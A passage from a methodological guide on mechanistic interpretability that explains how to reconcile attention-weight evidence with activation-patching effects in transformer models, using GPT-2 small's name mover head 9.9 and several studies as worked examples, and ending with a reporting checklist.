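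The vision-language study also shows that a model can answer wrongly even when its attention pattern is normal. Before any patching, the model answered 98.0% of the questions correctly. In 61.0% of the errors, it gave a letter that appeared nowhere in the image, such as "O" for "Q". The 100 heads were attending to the correct panel in 97.6% of those cases, so the model had located the letter but misidentified it.

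A patch can restore the later heads' attention patterns without restoring the answer. The heads may be copying damaged values, or an MLP may be incorrectly processing what they copy. The researcher can compare the heads' outputs with those in the clean run. If the outputs differ, restoring the clean values at the attended positions tests whether those values are the cause. If the outputs match, the problem is elsewhere, most likely in later layers.

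## What to conclude when the two methods disagree

Attention weights and patching effects measure different things, so a head can attend strongly to a word and have little effect when patched, or attend weakly and have a large effect. But the mismatch can also come from a mistake in the experiment, which is worth ruling out first.

### Checking that the disagreement is real

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an easy mistake to make when removing single heads. Huang audited existing code for doing this in GPT-2 small and found that it zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so the slice contained part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads on a copying task, using both this code and a corrected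 version that zeroes the head before the mixing. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top fives had no heads in common. Comparing attention patterns with the faulty results would have produced meaningless disagreements.

The researcher can catch this by recording the input to the output matrix during the patched run and confirming that only the chosen head's part has changed. Removing the patch should also restore the original output exactly.

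The metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the comparison arithmetic prompts. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so removing a head can't lower it on the arithmetic prompts. Near 100%, removing a head may make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log probability of the right answer can still change in both cases. Before interpreting a null result, it also helps to compare the head's stored outputs from the clean and corrupted runs to see whether the patch changed anything.

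### Rival explanations and how to separate them

The table lists the main explanations for a disagreement that remains after these checks, with one test for each. The last row covers cases where the methods agree.

| Attention and effect | Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attention, small effect | Attention sink | Measure the weight on unrelated texts | The same position still gets most of the weight |
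| | Small values | Plot contribution norms | The weight follows the content, but the contribution is small |
| | Backup | Remove the head while holding later components' outputs at their normal values | The effect grows |
| | Redundant input | Block each position that holds the information, then all of them together | Only the joint block has much effect |
| Weak attention, large effect | Large values | Set that one weight to zero after the softmax | This reproduces most of the effect |
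| | Indirect route | Repeat the patch with the positions in between held at their unpatched values | The effect disappears |
| | Off-distribution patch | Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | The effect disappears |
| Strong attention, large effect | Shared confound | Vary whatever the prompts have in common | One or both results disappear |

The test for a sink comes first because a no-op sink and an ordinary word with a small value vector both have small contributions, so contribution norms alone would not distinguish them. A broadcast sink is harder to spot. It can write a large vector, but if that vector is the same in both prompts, patching between them changes nothing, whereas zero ablation would reveal the sink.

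Holding later components fixed shows that something normally compensates for the head, but not which component does. Letting only one later head respond at a time can identify that component.

When patching a position has a large effect but a head attends to it only weakly, the researcher should zero the attention weight on that position in every head that could read it, not just in that one. Konda's elliptic-curve model shows why several explanations may need testing. The head Konda examined gave almost no attention to $a_9$, $a_{25}$ and $a_{26}$, though all three were among the ten inputs with the largest patching effects. But $a_{26}$ always equals $a_2 \times a_{13}$, so the model could get the same information from other inputs. Patching $a_{26}$ alone also usually produces a combination of values that no curve could have, even though each value came from a real curve. Patching $a_{31}$,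 the input with the largest effect, causes the same problem because it determines $a_{62}$, $a_{93}$ and $a_{124}$ together with inputs that have smaller indices. Changing $a_{31}$ in the input and recalculating those three would avoid the contradiction.

A head can also have a large effect without its attention pattern changing much between the prompts. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, and measured how the balance changed the model's preference between two answer words. They then patched either the attention patterns of selected heads or the heads' outputs. For three of the four symbol orderings, patching the outputs gave a recovery score of 0.85 to 0.92 (1 is perfect), while patching the attention patterns gave 0.12 to 0.35. For the fourth ordering, the scores were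 0.61 and 0.72 respectively. Comparing attention patterns would have missed most of what these heads did in three of the four cases.

### When the methods agree

Strong attention and a large effect can both support the wrong explanation if every prompt has the same accidental feature. Huang's copying prompts consist of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the model has to supply the fourth. The answer is always four tokens before the final word. A head that attends to the token four places back and copies it would have the expected attention pattern, and removing it would hurt performance, but it wouldn't be matching words as an induction head does. Testing sequences of varying length would expose the difference, while testing new prompts from the same template wouldn't.

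Huang doesn't claim that the important heads perform induction, and they probably don't. The five with the largest effects were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, none of which is an induction head in the IOI circuit.

The two methods can also agree on a head by coincidence, if the head's effect comes from something it attends to other than the supposed source. Blocking the head's attention to that source would reveal this.

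### Name mover head 9.9

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a good test of the procedure because its results conflict. The patching figures, with 95% confidence intervals, come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

| Evidence | Result | Conclusion from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Average weight of 0.58 on the right name | The model answers "Mary" because the head reads "Mary" |
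| Noising | +0.294 ± 0.037, 12th of 144 heads | The head plays a minor part |
| Denoising | +2.575 ± 0.073, 1st of 144 heads | The head does most of the work |

The attention and patching figures come from different set-ups. Zhang and Nanda's attention weight of 0.58 is an average over all three name movers, so it isn't specific to head 9.9. They measured it on clean prompts, in experiments that corrupted only the second "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The corruption doesn't affect an attention weight from a clean run, but the two figures still describe different prompts. A new study should record both measures in the same runs.

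The attention evidence is stronger than the pattern alone suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover head attended to a name, the more it wrote in favour of that name, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences. Together with their copying test, this makes it very likely that the head copies the name it attends to, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on that copy.

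Noising suggests that the model depends very little on head 9.9. The effect is 0.294, about 8% of the model's usual logit difference, and noising S-inhibition head 8.6, which works mainly by directing the name movers, has an effect four times as large. Denoising suggests the opposite, because restoring head 9.9 alone adds the equivalent of 72% of the usual logit difference. The gap between the two results is the interaction effect, −2.281 ± 0.066, so the head adds much less when the rest of the model is clean.

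The evidence is weak for the obvious explanation, that the backup name movers take over. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed head 9.9 together with each of the eight backups in turn, the largest cross-interaction was 0.146, and the eight interactions added up to only about 0.3.

The negative name movers look more important. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that on ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its score. In the IOI task, removing the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing all three name movers to the two negative heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that head 10.7 normally harms the task by 1.25 but helps by 0.27 once the name movers are gone.

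Copy suppression may also explain why the denoising effect is so large. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so when a patch restores head 9.9's output, head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and may not suppress the restored name. Noising and denoising agree more closely when the corruption only swaps the names. That would fit this explanation, since "Mary" stays in the prompt, but the smaller change in the activations could also explain it.

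The combined evidence supports the claim that head 9.9 reads the right name, copies it, and can strongly promote it in a run that lacks it. It doesn't show that the head is necessary or that it is unimportant. To find out how much suppression matters, a researcher could noise head 9.9 while holding both negative heads at their clean outputs, then repeat the test while holding the backup heads at their clean outputs instead. If the effect rises from 0.29 towards 2.6 in the first test but not the second, suppression is the main reason noising has so little effect.

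### Controls for heads and donors

A disagreement is worth explaining only if the patching effect clearly differs from the effect of an arbitrary patch. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses two controls to check this. The task is to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens that follow the rule ABA or ABB. Wessel took the activations of heads that seemed to carry the rule from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with only one.

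The first control patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The second patched the rule heads with activations from a donor prompt that had the same rule but entirely different tokens. This donor can transfer the rule but can't supply the right answer token. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ABA patterns.

| Model | No patch | Rule heads, same tokens | Rule heads, different tokens | Random heads |
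|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, changing the donor's tokens made no difference to the gain, so these heads seem to pass on the rule itself. In Gemma and Qwen, donors with different tokens produced only 69% and 52% of the original gain, which suggests that the heads also carry some information about the specific tokens. Patching random heads lowered accuracy in Gemma and raised it by 7 points in Llama, so we can't assume that a random patch does nothing.

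Random heads should ideally come from the same layers as the selected ones, since some layers matter more than others. Removing Huang's top five heads one at a time lowered the log probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. These heads clearly matter for copying, but removing them also lowered the log probability by about 0.27 on the arithmetic prompts, and the difference between the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). A larger rerun gave even weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274), so Huang doesn't conclude that the heads are specific to copying.

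### A null that repeats the search

The top-scoring heads in a large search score well partly by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had an effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about seven of them. Wessel corrects for this by randomly reversing the signs of the measured effects for each prompt pair, averaging each head's effects over the pairs, and recording the largest average. This is repeated many times, and a head counts as significant only if its actual average effect exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

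This works for choosing individual heads, but a longer selection procedure needs a null that repeats every step. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of machine learning on repeated measurements, reports that with eight candidate models and no real effect, a test that refitted only the winning model gave a false positive 24% of the time. Repeating the choice of model in every null trial reduced this to 4%.

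Li and colleagues apply the same principle to attention heads. They ranked all 384 heads in Pythia-410M by how much each contributes directly to the preference between the answer words. They then tested the top 192 individually, kept 48, and built a set of up to 12 by adding one head at a time. For the null trials, they randomly swapped the labels "more B" and "less B" within matched pairs of prompts and repeated the entire search 99 times, recomputing the averages used as patches. The real set scored higher than every null set, which gives p = 1/100 = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 trials can produce.

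Only one of the four orderings had enough distinct prompts for the test. The null is also fairly easy to beat, because swapping labels at random cancels most of the effect that the heads are supposed to explain, typically leaving about a tenth of it with 96 pairs. The test therefore shows that the search found more than noise, but not that the chosen heads are better than others. Comparing them with random sets of heads from the same layers is more informative on that point. Removing the chosen heads eliminated 87% of the symbol balance's effect in this ordering, compared with 7% for the random sets.

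### Held-out prompts and repeated extraction

Researchers should choose heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The second set has to contain different prompts, which using separate batches doesn't guarantee. In three of Li and colleagues' orderings, a given number of Bs and Cs allows only one sequence, so the selection and evaluation batches contained the same inputs.

Their test with ordinary sentences is stronger. The model read 16 reports and judged which of two states had more support. Removing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports. So the heads have some influence beyond the prompts used to find them. But when Li and colleagues kept the same heads and measured the model's preference between the two words in each of 256 random pairs,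 only 6% of the results met their standard for strong reuse. The role of these heads evidently depends a good deal on which answers the researcher compares.

Repeating the extraction shows whether the same components keep appearing. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend drawing at least 100 datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and extracting a circuit from each. They compare circuits by Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 would score 14/26 = 0.54. The average in their experiments was 0.561, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They used fast approximations to patching, which add noise, so exact patching may give more stable results. Still, if a head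 appears in only half of the extractions, a disagreement about it probably doesn't need a mechanistic explanation.

### What to report

A report that combines attention patterns with patching should state:

- the exact claim, including the task, the head, and the positions it reads from and writes to
- how the clean and corrupted prompts differ, and which prompts served for selection and which for testing
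- the point in the head where the patch was applied, the replacement value and the metric
- attention weights and contribution norms from the same runs as the patching effects
- noising and denoising effects, their interaction, and how much each varies between prompts
- results for random heads from the same layers, and for donors that keep the rule but change the tokens
- how many heads the search considered, and whether the null repeated the whole search
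- how often repeated extraction found the same heads
- which rival explanations the researcher tested and which remain open
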